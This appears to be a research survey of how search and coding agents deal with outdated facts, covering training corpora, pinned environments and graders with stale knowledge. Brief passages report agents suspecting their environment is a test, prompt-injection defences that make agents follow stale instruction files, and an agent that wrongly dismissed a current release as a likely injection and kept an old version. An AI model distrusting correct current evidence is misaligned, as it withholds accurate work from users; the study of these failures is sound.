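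Forecasts also complicate the weighing, because they describe a date later than their own. *Belief Revision Revisited* (2005) describes a television forecast of rain in Paris next Sunday, followed a day later by a forecast of rain or snow. The two don't contradict each other, so the revision rules would keep the firm belief that it will rain. A sensible viewer would drop that belief, because the second forecast is meant to replace the first. But no forecast, however recent, should outweigh a reliable report of what happened. Fiction shouldn't count as evidence about the real date, but a search tool may well return a page from a novel set in 2030 with no label marking it as fiction.

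Copies create the opposite problem, in which one piece of evidence looks like several. Two days after PayPal's announcement, The Green Sheet (2026), a payments trade publication, reprinted it as *PayPal appoints Enrique Lores as CEO*. The reprint has a later date but adds practically no evidence that the appointment is real. The agent should multiply the odds again only for independent evidence. Suppose the agent with the wrong date finds a second document that is 20 times more likely if the change is real. Its probability should rise from 32% to 91% if that document rests on separate information, but stay at 32% if the document is a copy.

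Independence is a matter of degree. A journalist who phones the company before writing the story still depends on it for the facts, but has checked that the announcement is genuine, which may be what is in doubt.

A source's authority also depends on the subject and the period in question. PayPal is a better source than any newspaper on who its chief executive is, though not necessarily on how good he is. A 2024 profile of Chriss on its website is excellent evidence of who ran the company in 2024, but poor evidence of who runs it today. For a question about the present, the agent should look for the latest period that a reliable source describes and allow for how quickly that kind of fact changes.

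### When suspicion is justified

Sometimes it is right to doubt a surprising announcement. On 25 August 2000, Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases, issued one in the name of the technology company Emulex. It falsely announced that the chief executive had resigned, that regulators were investigating the company and that a reported profit was a loss. Several news organisations republished the release. Emulex's shares fell from $103.94 to $43 in 16 minutes, according to *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Six days after the release, the SEC (2000) alleged that Mark Jakob, a former Internet Wire employee, had sent it in by email.

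A reader that morning could have found the resignation reported in several places with a fresh date, apparently from the company itself. All of those reports came from a single email. The hoax ended when Emulex, contacted through a separate channel, told Nasdaq that the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75, above where they had started.

The PayPal announcement was surprising too, but it appeared on the company's own website, and PayPal also filed a formal notice with the regulator. A forger would have had to plant false documents in both places. An agent that finds only a news story can look for the filing, which takes one or two more searches. Suspicion is useful when it leads to a check like this, but harmful when the agent treats its surprise as proof of a forgery and stops there.

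An agent should be more suspicious of a report when similar documents often turn out to be false and when the event was improbable beforehand. A report that someone's birthplace has changed deserves more doubt than one that a chief executive has left. An agent that thinks no time has passed will find almost every piece of real news improbable, but the pattern of surprises can help it find the error. If one page is surprising and everything else fits, that page is probably wrong, but if unrelated pages about companies, elections and football clubs all seem to come from the future, the agent is much more likely to have the date wrong than so many publishers are to have made the same mistake.

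An agent might suspect that someone has built the whole environment as a test, with invented pages, and this reasoning can't easily rule that out. A test would explain the notice, the filing and the news stories, so finding more of them wouldn't count against the suspicion. For an agent in training, the suspicion can even be correct, since some developers train search agents on invented worlds.

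## Search agents trained on old, live and invented corpora

Developers often train search agents on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Some let agents search the live web during training, and others have fairly recently turned to invented corpora to address problems with the Wikipedia copy. It is hard to isolate how the age of the documents affects the resulting agents, because the corpora also differ in many other ways and researchers test nearly all the agents on old questions.

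### The 2018 encyclopedia and its questions

Search-R1 is the design researchers most often copy or compare their own agents with. Jin and colleagues open their paper with the need for "up-to-date information", but their copy of Wikipedia dates from 20 December 2018. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) explains that the researchers who prepared that copy removed tables, lists and infoboxes (the panels of key facts beside an article) and cut the remaining text into about 21 million passages of 100 words. A company's infobox usually names its chief executive, so the copy lacks the most convenient source for a question like the one about PayPal, even if the question is about 2018.

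The training questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Jin and colleagues tested the agent on these two sets and five others, using the same copy of Wikipedia throughout. Their larger agent averaged 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for the same model after reinforcement learning without a search tool. The gap was smaller on TriviaQA's quiz questions, where the agent that could search scored 63.8% and the one that couldn't scored 53.9%. This suggests that a model can earn most of the available reward on some question sets from memory.

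*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes research agents that train on a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, but are tested with live search.

Zhang and colleagues, who built SearchGym, audited Search-R1's training questions. They showed each question and its stored answer to a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, and asked it about four kinds of defect. It found one in 20.64% of the data:

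| Defect | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive | 12.75% | Number of conference titles won by the University of Georgia: stored answer 13, now 16 |
| Unclear | 4.71% | A question about a television episode that lacks its main verb |
| Factual error | 2.82% | Name of the monkey in *The Lion King*: stored answer "Kwaheri", correct answer "Rafiki" |
| Mixed languages | 0.36% | A question mostly in Spanish with a stored answer in English |

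The question about the rank of India's economy, whose stored answer is "seventh", is among the time-sensitive ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this group as questions whose stored answers no longer match the world, but they asked the auditing model only whether the answer changes over time, giving "Who is the current CEO of Apple?" as an example. A question about a company that has had the same boss since 2018 would therefore count too. The 12.75% is the share of questions whose answers can go out of date, and the share whose answers had done so may be much smaller.

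The auditing model also had a knowledge cutoff. Its instructions contained only the question and the stored answer, so it could easily miss changes after its training. One published example shows that the categories can overlap. The stored answer to a question about India's second-longest-serving chief minister is Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister. Zhang and colleagues class this as a factual error and give Naveen Patnaik as the right answer. But Patnaik only reached second place in 2023, so an agent with an encyclopedia from 2018 couldn't have found that answer.

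Zhang and colleagues blame such defects for unstable training. In the public logs of one Search-R1 run, the reward swings widely and then collapses after about 160 training steps. Jin and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with GRPO, but training on the same questions remained stable with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Bad answer keys therefore can't be the whole explanation. Such a collapse also isn't evidence that the agent prefers old facts, since an agent can fail in many ways unrelated to dates.

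### Missing pages and outdated pages

An old collection may contain an outdated version of a page or lack the page altogether. Zhao and colleagues took three sets of multi-step questions labeled with the Wikipedia pages that contain the evidence, and searched for those pages in the 2018 copy. They couldn't find 295,331 of them. Of the 9,000 questions they used for training, 3,321 (37%) lacked evidence that the agent needed.

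The agent trained with Search-R1's method answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, even though the marked evidence was missing. Questions it got wrong on every attempt produced no update, and neither did the 831 it got right on every attempt. On the other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, some attempts earned a reward and others didn't, so these questions could still harm training.

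Zhao and colleagues think the agent earned many of these rewards by guessing correctly from memory. Some may have come from other pages that happened to contain the answer. To the extent that they are right, training on the old collection taught the agent to recall answers. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such questions, so the problem wasn't specific to one method.

The researchers then added the missing pages and trained all four methods again. On identical tests, the agents trained on the repaired collection scored two to six percentage points higher. When the researchers trained and tested on the same collection, Search-R1's simple reward for the final answer came third on the original, with about 36%, and first on the repaired one, with 49.5%. All four methods scored within about a point of one another on the original collection, so their order there means little.

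As a check, Zhao and colleagues removed every training question whose evidence was missing. The choice of collection then changed results by about a point or less. This is good evidence that missing pages caused the damage, but it doesn't settle the effect of outdated pages, because the repair added pages without updating the old ones.

An agent could well learn opposite habits from missing pages and outdated ones. It can be rewarded for answering from memory when a page is missing, and it is rewarded for setting newer knowledge aside when an outdated page matches the answer key. The 2018 copy contains both, so an agent trained on it might learn to rely too much on memory, too much on whatever it retrieves, or too much on each in different situations.

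In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a search tool that returned random passages, an extreme case of missing evidence. The agent quickly stopped searching and finished training with an average score of 24.1%, compared with 43.0% for an agent trained with the best search tool. An agent trained with a keyword search that found a little of the evidence learned to search more often to compensate. So poor evidence doesn't always push an agent towards memory, but it seems to when more searching wouldn't help.

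### Training on the live web

An obvious alternative to an old collection is the live web. *DeepResearcher* (2025) describes an early large-scale attempt to train an agent with real web searches. Its developers had to deal with limits on the number of queries, websites that block automated visitors, pages in irregular formats and slow connections. According to the paper, the trained agent made plans, checked answers against several sources, changed its approach when a search failed, and reported when it couldn't find an exact answer.

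Abstaining and cross-checking would both help an agent deal with changing facts. An agent that checks several sources might notice that they disagree, but it could also find ten pages from 2024 that all name Chriss and take their agreement as confirmation. Cross-checking protects against outdated facts only if the agent looks at when each source was written.

Live search also updates only the documents, not the stored answers. If the questions are undated and come from an old set, the answer key is older than the evidence, and training with live search might even teach the agent to favor old facts.

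The cost of web search is easier to establish. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run takes 720,000 searches, with eight attempts at each question and three searches per attempt, and costs more than $500, or less than a tenth of a cent per search. A company could easily afford one run, but researchers who want to compare methods need many. Zhao and colleagues did about a hundred for their study, which would have cost about $50,000 at this rate. They say they used local collections throughout because of the price of web search.

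### Storing part of the web

In *LiteResearcher*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to get the variety of the web without its cost and instability by storing about 32 million real web pages, from more than a million domains, on their own machines. The agent made 73.2 million calls to the local search and browsing tools during training. If all of these had been paid searches at Zhang and colleagues' rate, they would have cost about $50,000.

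Li and colleagues built the questions and the collection together:

1. A language model wrote questions and answers from a starting set of articles, including Wikipedia and BBC News.
2. The researchers deleted the article behind each question from the collection, so that the agent had to find the answer elsewhere.
3. A language model checked each question against seven criteria, such as whether it was ambiguous and whether its answer was verifiable.
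4. For each question that passed, the researchers searched the live web and added related pages to the collection.
5. Before each stage of training, the agent tried every question eight times, and the researchers kept those it got right between one and seven times.

This world is frozen, but it is much newer than the 2018 encyclopedia, and it contains many independent pages on the same subject. Checking a claim across sources is one of the five basic skills Li and colleagues want the agent to learn. Most of their published example questions name a date or a period, such as one about a railway line on the day part of it opened in November 2023. The answers to such questions don't change, so a developer can safely store them. But one undated question asks whether a brand of milk powder contains sucrose, and the manufacturer could change the recipe at any time.

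The stored answer can be outdated, because it comes from the original article and the researchers collect the other pages afterwards. If the article was two years old and the fact had changed since, the agent would find mostly newer pages and lose reward for using them. The final filter would remove the question if the agent gave the new answer in all eight attempts, since it would then score zero. If the agent sometimes gave the old answer, the filter would keep the question, and GRPO would make the old answer more likely. Li and colleagues' criteria may remove many such questions before they reach the filter.

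They tested the finished agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the live web. It solved 71.3% of the tasks in GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, about level with the far larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 71.2%. An agent can evidently learn to search the live web without using it during reinforcement learning. The agent did less well on Seal-0, a set of questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful pages, scoring 41.8% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 53.4%. The difference may come from the size of the models, but Seal-0 is closer than GAIA to a situation where an agent must choose between an old page and a new one.

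### Search results that a model makes up

ZeroSearch (Sun et al., 2025) replaces the search engine with a language model. The agent sends a query and the model writes text that looks like search results, so nobody has to store documents or pay for searches.

In such a world, the training cutoff of the model that writes the results serves as the snapshot date unless someone supplies newer facts, because the model can otherwise use only what it learned in training, its instructions and what it makes up. If the agent and the simulated search engine are models with similar cutoffs, the results will rarely contain news that wasn't in the agent's training data. The agent then gets little practice in accepting a surprising fact from a page, which is the skill it would need for PayPal's announcement.

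Li and colleagues object that such simulations can't reproduce whole web pages faithfully. Zhang and colleagues found that the released ZeroSearch agent made only about one search per question on difficult research tasks, while most of the other agents they tested made between three and seven. Searching so little would be a poor way to check whether a fact has changed, but it doesn't show that the agent gives its memory more weight than the search results.

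### How SearchGym invents a world

Zhang and colleagues designed SearchGym so that its documents and answer key would agree, because both come from the same list of facts. They first planned what kinds of things the world contains, such as people, cities, countries, companies and universities, and how these can relate to one another. For example, a city lies in exactly one country, and a person has at most one spouse. A program then filled in this plan with invented names and facts.

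A language model wrote a Wikipedia-style page for each of about 3,600 people, places and organisations. It had to include every fact on a sheet it was given, add no names, dates or numbers of its own, and avoid any hint that the world was fictional. Each page got its own web address, so the agent would have to search, read short extracts and decide which page to open, as it would on the real web.

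The researchers then checked whether an agent could find each connection between two pages. They wrote 15 search queries per connection and kept the connection only if at least five queries returned the page in question. They used the remaining connections to build more than 41,000 questions, some of which require up to twelve steps. The documents and questions together cost about $50. The check shows that a search can find the page, but the accuracy of the fact on that page still depends on whether the language model followed its instructions.

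In one of these questions, the agent has to find the official language of the country where a man named Gholir Hayami was born. The correct path leads from Hayami to the city of Riverside, then to the country of Ythrel, and then to its official language, Fhalth. An agent trained on the live web gave up early and answered "English".

Riverside is also a real city in California. In this invented world, an agent gets rewarded for believing the page, not for relying on what it remembers about Riverside. An invented world therefore removes much of the reward for recall and gives the agent practice in accepting pages that contradict its memory. This should make the agent less likely to disbelieve current evidence, but it might also make it too ready to believe a hoax, since SearchGym contains no false pages.

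However, the agent may begin to remember invented facts, such as that Riverside is in Ythrel, because the training set contains about eleven questions for every page and the agent goes through it several times. SearchGym's test uses new questions about the same pages, so some of the improvement it measures may come from memory of the invented world. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 17.6% of the simpler test questions correctly before training and 75.0% afterwards.

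SearchGym's world also doesn't change over time. Each person, company or city has a single page, and the pages are meant to be consistent with one another, so the agent never finds an old page that conflicts with a newer one. An agent that repeats whatever it retrieves gets the same reward as one that compares dates. Zhang and colleagues could add a second version of some pages, in which a company has a new boss or a city has a new mayor.

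### What the comparison can tell

Zhang and colleagues compared agents trained in all these kinds of world except the large web copy. The agents in the table below all started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of scores gives the average over Search-R1's seven question sets, with the agents searching the 2018 Wikipedia. The other two columns give scores on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, a set of hard search tasks, with the agents searching the live web. These scores count a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The live-web results for Search-R1 and ZeroSearch appear in the July 2026 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. ASearcher, by Gao and colleagues, has two versions, one trained on a local Wikipedia collection and the other on the live web.

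| Agent | Training world | Seven sets, 2018 Wikipedia | GAIA, live web | xbench, live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | Invented pages, then briefly the 2018 Wikipedia | 58.6% | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| ASearcher, local version | Local Wikipedia collection | 56.6% | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| ASearcher, web version | Live web | 54.6% | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| Search-R1 (PPO) | 2018 Wikipedia | 52.6% | 31.1% | 27.0% |
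| ZeroSearch | Results written by a model | 39.9% | 25.2% | 23.0% |

Search-R1 scores higher here than in its developers' paper because Zhang and colleagues used a newer version of the agent and graded answers with a language model, so differently worded answers could count as correct.

Factors other than invented facts could explain SearchGym's lead. Zhang and colleagues used the agents that the other teams had released and didn't retrain them under equal conditions. The agents practised on different questions, and SearchGym's questions became harder in planned stages. Without the harder stage, its GAIA score fell from 42.7% to 28.2%, so the order and difficulty of the questions account for a large part of its success. Its agent also trained for 200 steps on the 2018 Wikipedia to get used to real articles.

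The ability to open pages mattered too. SearchGym's agent opened about 0.9 pages per question on the live tasks, while both versions of ASearcher opened fewer than 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues used a tool that returned the full text automatically instead of letting the agent choose pages, the GAIA score dropped to 35.9%. Choosing and opening pages would also help with outdated facts, because a short extract often doesn't show when its page was written. GPT-5.6 Luna opened none of its eighteen results before it said that Chriss was still running PayPal.

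The fairest comparison between a stored collection and the live web is between the two versions of ASearcher, one trained on each. The local version is ahead by two points on the seven question sets. When both are tested on the live web, the web version scores 12.6 points higher on GAIA and 11 points lower on xbench. The GAIA subset has only 103 questions, so the lead there is 13 questions, and the average of the two live scores is almost the same for both versions (34.6% for the local version and 35.4% for the web version). Training on the live web seems to bring no clear general advantage, even when the agent is tested there.

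### Why these tests can't reveal a preference for old facts

None of this shows whether training on the old encyclopedia makes agents prefer outdated facts. In the seven main tests, every agent, including the one trained on the live web, answers from the 2018 Wikipedia. The judge is instructed to check only whether each answer is equivalent to the one in an old answer key. If the stored answer is that India has the world's seventh-largest economy, an agent that correctly says it is now fourth would be marked wrong, while one that strongly preferred old facts would be marked right.

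The effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose the test questions are time-sensitive as often as the audited training questions, at 12.75%, and that one in six of those answers has changed. An agent that always gave the current answer would then lose about two percentage points:

12.75% × 1/6 ≈ 2.1%

That is as large as the gap between ASearcher's two versions. The web version probably didn't lose its points this way, since it too could find only old pages during the test. But a two-point difference can't show which version is better at finding current facts.

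Tests on the live web avoid the old documents, but they often avoid changing facts too. A GAIA question that Zhang and colleagues discuss starts from a NASA picture taken in the first week of August 2015 and asks for the name of an architectural firm "as of June 2023". The dates are there to keep the answer the same. The question is a fair test of searching, but an agent could answer it without having to decide which of two answers is current.

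The same difficulty affects the follow-up study in which Jin and colleagues trained agents on the 2018 Wikipedia and then gave them Google Search. The agent trained with the best search engine improved from 26.5% to 60.3% on a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions. Its score hardly changed on a set of graduate-level science questions. These results show that an agent trained on an old corpus can use a search engine it has never seen. But SimpleQA's questions were chosen to have answers that don't change, and Google covers far more pages than the 2018 copy. The gains probably come from pages that were missing before, so they are little evidence of what the agent does when an old page and a new one disagree.

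A cleaner experiment would change the snapshot date and nothing else. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether search agents decline to answer flawed multi-step questions, made a small comparison of this kind. It ran one large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with the Wikipedia copy from December 2018 and again with one from August 2019, to check that the older copy hadn't distorted its results. Each of its five measures changed by less than two percentage points. The comparison was enough for that purpose, but it is very limited evidence about what training teaches, because the copies are less than eight months apart and the model wasn't trained further on either.

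In the full experiment, one agent would train on each of two copies of Wikipedia that differ only in date. Swapping the 2018 copy for one from 2026 wouldn't be enough, because the newer copy would also contain more articles, and Zhao and colleagues found that added pages alone can raise scores by several points. Even the August 2019 copy yields about 6% more passages than the December 2018 copy. Researchers would have to keep the same articles in both copies, take the stored answers for each agent from the copy it trains on, and test both agents on pages that disagree about something that has since changed.

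## Web and coding agents trained in ageing environments

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) kept the articles, products and tasks on a set of websites the same and changed only the sites' design. Only the interface ages, such as where the search box is and what a button does. This is close to training agents on two encyclopedias that differ only in date, which nobody appears to have done. Coding agents face a similar problem, because new releases of software packages give functions new names and parameters.

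### Keeping a website, a program and a clock still

Real shopping sites constantly change their prices and stock, so developers train agents on copies. WebShop, for example, contains about 1.18 million products collected from Amazon, and the same search returns the same products in every training run.

Coding environments need the same treatment, because most programs depend on packages that other people keep changing. Pinning a package fixes its exact version. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a coding benchmark, stores its projects in sealed images and identifies each by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. If the contents change, the digest no longer matches.

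A copied site can still behave differently over time if it reads the real date. Suppose a developer copies an airline's site in October 2024, with flights up to the end of that year. The task "book a flight for next Friday" works for a few weeks and then becomes impossible. To prevent this, the developer can make the environment report 14 October 2024 as today's date whenever training runs. Playwright, the software that controls the browser in TimeWarp, has a function that fixes the date a page reads.

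An agent trained with a fixed clock could learn a false date, because it is repeatedly rewarded for treating October 2024 as the present. It could also learn to read the date from the screen. Memorising the date works as well as reading it if every environment has the same date, but only reading works if the dates differ.

Pinned packages could also teach agents to stick with old versions. The tests in a pinned project run against the installed versions, so an agent that upgrades a package risks breaking them and usually gains nothing. Keeping old versions is sensible in an existing project but a poor way to start a new one. Developers can also reward agents for adapting to newer versions. *ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to rewrite old code for a newer version of a library, given a note about what changed.

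Memory can help in these environments too. Nearly all the code changes in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* predate the tested models' training cutoffs, and three Claude models reproduced 14–19% of a sample of changes almost word for word. They didn't measurably complete more work on the projects they had memorised, but the margin of error was 12 to 18 percentage points, so an effect is still possible.

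### The same tasks on six versions of a site

TimeWarp has an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with Wikinews articles in a BBC-style layout, and a shop adapted from WebShop. Each site comes in six versions. Five imitate designs from roughly 2000 to 2025, and the sixth has a minimal design.

Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals, such as ordering a certain product or checking whether two articles appeared on the same day. An agent can attempt each goal on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. They used 128 goals for training and kept 103 for testing.

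The designs require different steps. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and has no tables of contents. On the news site from 2024, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search, and the newest shop has pop-up advertisements. People completed 97.1% of the goals on every version, so the redesigns didn't make the goals themselves harder.

The facts in the snapshot never change. One goal is to name the current mayor of New York City "according to the article on NYC", and the stored answer is Eric Adams. Zohran Mamdani took over in January 2026, but the stored answer is still correct because the goal specifies the article. For the same reason, the task can't show whether an agent would notice that the article is out of date.

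Agents that work from images had the most trouble with redesigns, even without extra training. Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the version of the site, when it saw screenshots with the clickable elements marked. When the same model read the page's HTML, it scored between 20.4% and 27.8%.

Ishmam and Marino then trained text-based agents on some versions and tested them on all six. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a small language model:

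| Trained on | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 (newest) | Version 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1–5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

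Training on the oldest version barely improved the agent's score on that version and almost halved its score on the newest. Training on the newest version hurt the agent most on the oldest, so it had specialised in the design it trained on rather than in old designs generally. Llama-3.1 8B didn't always follow this pattern. After training on the oldest version, it scored 18.1% on that version but only 7.1% on the newest. After training on the newest, it did about equally well on all six versions.

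Training on five versions helped even on the sixth, which the agent had never seen. But it also gave the agent about five times as many examples, so the variety of designs may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test, adding examples from a single version soon stopped helping, while adding examples from all six kept helping. But the two groups of agents in that test also differed in which parts of the examples they learned from.

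Ishmam and Marino also prove a result that favours variety. Suppose an agent trains on k versions with M examples from each. With high probability, its average error on a new version exceeds its training error by at most

C/√(kM) + C/√k

where C depends on the set of possible models and the confidence required. More examples of any kind shrink the first term, but only more versions shrink the second. With one version, the second term stays at C however many examples the developer adds, and with five it falls to about 0.45C. The proof treats versions as independent random draws, although real redesigns build on earlier ones. C is also enormous for a real language model, so the formula is a guide to what helps and can't predict an agent's score.

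Retraining on one version after another doesn't solve the problem either. Agents trained on the minimal version and then on the oldest scored lower on the minimal version after the second round of training.

### Collecting plans instead of clicks

Developers often train web agents by having them imitate recordings of people using a site. A redesign can make those recordings useless, because the buttons have moved. TimeTraj, the method that Ishmam and Marino developed, records a plan that should survive a redesign:

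1. Three language models draft a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person works through the task on one version of the site and adds checkpoints to the plan, without mentioning anything specific to that version.
3. A stronger model, GPT-5, follows the plan on all six versions.
4. A judge discards the attempts that fail.

This produced 757 successful recordings for 768 training tasks. In small trials without human corrections, the success rate was 60–70%. On a sample of 20 goals, a person took 27 seconds per goal to correct a plan, compared with almost two minutes to record the task by hand.

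The smaller agent then learns to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions. Averaged over the six versions, Qwen-3 4B improved from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. When the same models imitated only the actions, again on all six versions, they scored 18.5% and 0.3%, so seeing many designs was not enough to improve them. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that already reasons at length before acting got slightly worse, from 28.8% to 27.4%.

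All of this training is imitation, with no reinforcement learning. An agent that learns from reward tries its own routes through a site, so it might specialise less in one version of the site, or it might find shortcuts that work only on that version.

### Documentation that moved to other projects

Technical documentation also changes quickly, but old material often survives somewhere else. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) uses 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. It also uses snapshots of the documentation and code of ten related projects from October 2024 and October 2025. Between the two snapshots, the number of documents from LangChain itself fell from 11,037 to 3,628.

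The researchers broke the answers into 640 key facts and had a language model judge which documents supported each one. The 2025 copy still supported all but one of the facts, so it supported the answers to 202 of the 203 questions.

The main reason is that code and explanations had moved to related projects or already had equivalents there. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, while the share from LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit, rose from 16.1% to 22.6%. For one question about an import error, nearly all of the 12 relevant documents in 2024 came from LangChain. A year later, there were 26 relevant documents from six projects, with the most from LlamaIndex.

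Kuissi and colleagues also ranked 14 retrieval systems on both copies. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of systems that keep their order, subtracts the pairs that swap, and divides by the total number of pairs. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs. For the share of relevant documents found in the first 50 results, τ was 0.978, which corresponds to a single swap:

(90 − 1) / 91 = 0.978

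The order was less stable when based on how many of the key facts the first 20 results covered, with a τ of 0.692, or about 14 swapped pairs.

This result supports using old documentation to compare search tools. But the key facts come from old answers, so the study shows that those answers still have support somewhere, not that they are still the best advice. For example, an agent could find the old method in LlamaIndex's code and recommend it to somebody using the current LangChain. The researchers also judged the documents afresh for each copy, and the stable ranking depends on this.

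Kuissi and colleagues think that Wikipedia may behave differently because the information itself changes, and the correct answer may change with it. When a company gets a new chief executive, an editor replaces the name in the article, and the old answer doesn't move to another site. Researchers might then need a new set of key facts for each copy of Wikipedia.

### Old code from missing knowledge or from preference

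A coding agent may use an outdated function because it hasn't learned the new one. It shows a preference for the old function only if it has learned the new one, or has it in its context, and still chooses the old one.

Missing knowledge explains much of what *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found. The paper tested eleven models on 270 changes that Python libraries had made after December 2023, when the models' knowledge had already ended. Each prompt described a change and asked for code that used it. With only a short description, 74.6% of the answers made some use of the change, and 42.6% of those ran without an error. Full documentation raised the figures to 92.9% and 66.4%, probably because a model can't reliably guess the parameters of a function it has never seen.

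A smaller part of the failures seems to come from habit. When the models had documentation, reasoned step by step and checked their answers at the end, 195 of the 2,970 answers still failed to adopt the change. About 56 of these used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one. Another 82 ignored the requested change. For example, GPT-4o mini used the older NumPy function `unique` although the prompt asked for `unique_values`. Old habits may therefore account for roughly 2–5% of all answers. The models were fairly old, and none could run code or look anything up.

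The version numbers that models choose are stronger evidence of a preference. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to write a version number beside each library they used. Depending on the model, the typical choice was 9 to 31 months older than the training cutoff. Both ends of that range are uncertain because the researchers got those two cutoffs by asking the models. But GPT-5.4's developer publishes its cutoff, and that model's typical choice was still about 16 months older.

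Wang and colleagues suggest that the lag is so long because a version released years before the cutoff appears in far more training text than a recent one. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for a lag of this length. For `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the choices were version 2.31.0. The preference is learned, probably during pretraining, and the study can't show whether reinforcement learning in pinned environments strengthens it.

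*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) uses tasks that can be solved with either a current function or a deprecated one, meaning one that still works but that its developers advise against using and may later remove. The researchers score each answer twice, once accepting only the current function and once accepting either. The difference between the scores shows how often the model relies on the deprecated function. It was 3.66 percentage points when the model could consult documentation and 29.27 points with another way of adapting the model. The gap alone doesn't show whether a model knew the current function, but the small gap with documentation suggests that models use deprecated functions partly because they don't know the current ones.

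### When the agent can look up the latest version

Agents with tools can look up current package versions, but they still sometimes use old ones. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran two coding agents three times on each of 60 small tasks and checked the versions of the packages they added. The agent running Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the valid runs, and the one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

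The results depended heavily on how the agents added a package. In the npm and PyPI tasks, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release, and none of the versions were outdated. GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other jobs automatically, has no such command, and all 60 runs there used outdated versions. For example, the agents wrote version 4 of one common component when the latest release was 7.0.1. They used new releases when a tool supplied them, so the main problem was relying on memory without checking.

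One DeepSeek run does show a preference for older versions. The agent saw that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Other choices of old versions were sensible, such as an early version of Kotlin for a project that had to work with Java 7.

Whether an agent checks documentation or release notes also depends on the program that runs the model. In *Update from Hell* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so in 18 of 203 upgrade tasks with one program and in 97 with another. The model was the same, so the difference can't come from its training.

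An agent can also follow outdated information because it comes from a source with more authority. Many projects contain an instruction file that the agent reads before it starts. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that two agents followed an outdated instruction file in most choices, even though the current code contradicted it. The researchers attribute this to training that ranks instructions above text from tools, which protects agents against hidden commands in files and web pages. After they added a sentence giving existing code priority, the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices.

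### A new release mistaken for an attack

Sharma and colleagues also built YUL, a tool that blocks outdated versions and shows the agent which release to use. With YUL, agents ended up using the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated runs with Claude and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to take control of an agent) in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two other runs. In one case its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist", although version 7 was the current release. The agent disbelieved current evidence because the release was unfamiliar to it.

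Claude's output showed no such suspicion, but the comparison is unfair to DeepSeek. Claude's program includes an instruction to treat messages from tools like YUL as coming from the user, while DeepSeek's program displayed the same message as an unexplained error, which looks rather like an attack. The experiment therefore can't show whether DeepSeek distrusted new releases or was reasonably cautious about an unknown sender, or whether pinned training environments contributed.

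The suspicion did little harm when it led to a check. In only two runs did it cause DeepSeek to keep the old version. In another run, DeepSeek compared the suggested release codes with GitHub's official records, found that they matched, and accepted the update.

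## Graders whose knowledge is out of date

DeepSeek's reasoning included the false claim that version 7 didn't exist, which affected a single run. A judge that made the same mistake during training would withhold the reward from every attempt that used version 7, and the agent could learn to avoid that version.

An outdated answer key and an outdated judge can both penalize a correct current answer, but they need different fixes. If the grader matches strings, changing "Alex Chriss" to "Enrique Lores" in the key is enough. A judge model also uses what it learned in training, which is its only source of information if it has neither search tools nor the stored answer.

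### Judges that see the stored answer

Showing the judge an up-to-date reference doesn't always solve the problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and asked thirteen judges to mark answers strictly against the replacements. On FreshQA, a question set that includes changing facts, GPT-4o marked 97.1% of answers correctly with the original references. When the references were replaced with random names of the same type, it marked only 64.3% correctly. Errors were most common when the answer matched the reference but both contradicted the judge's memory.

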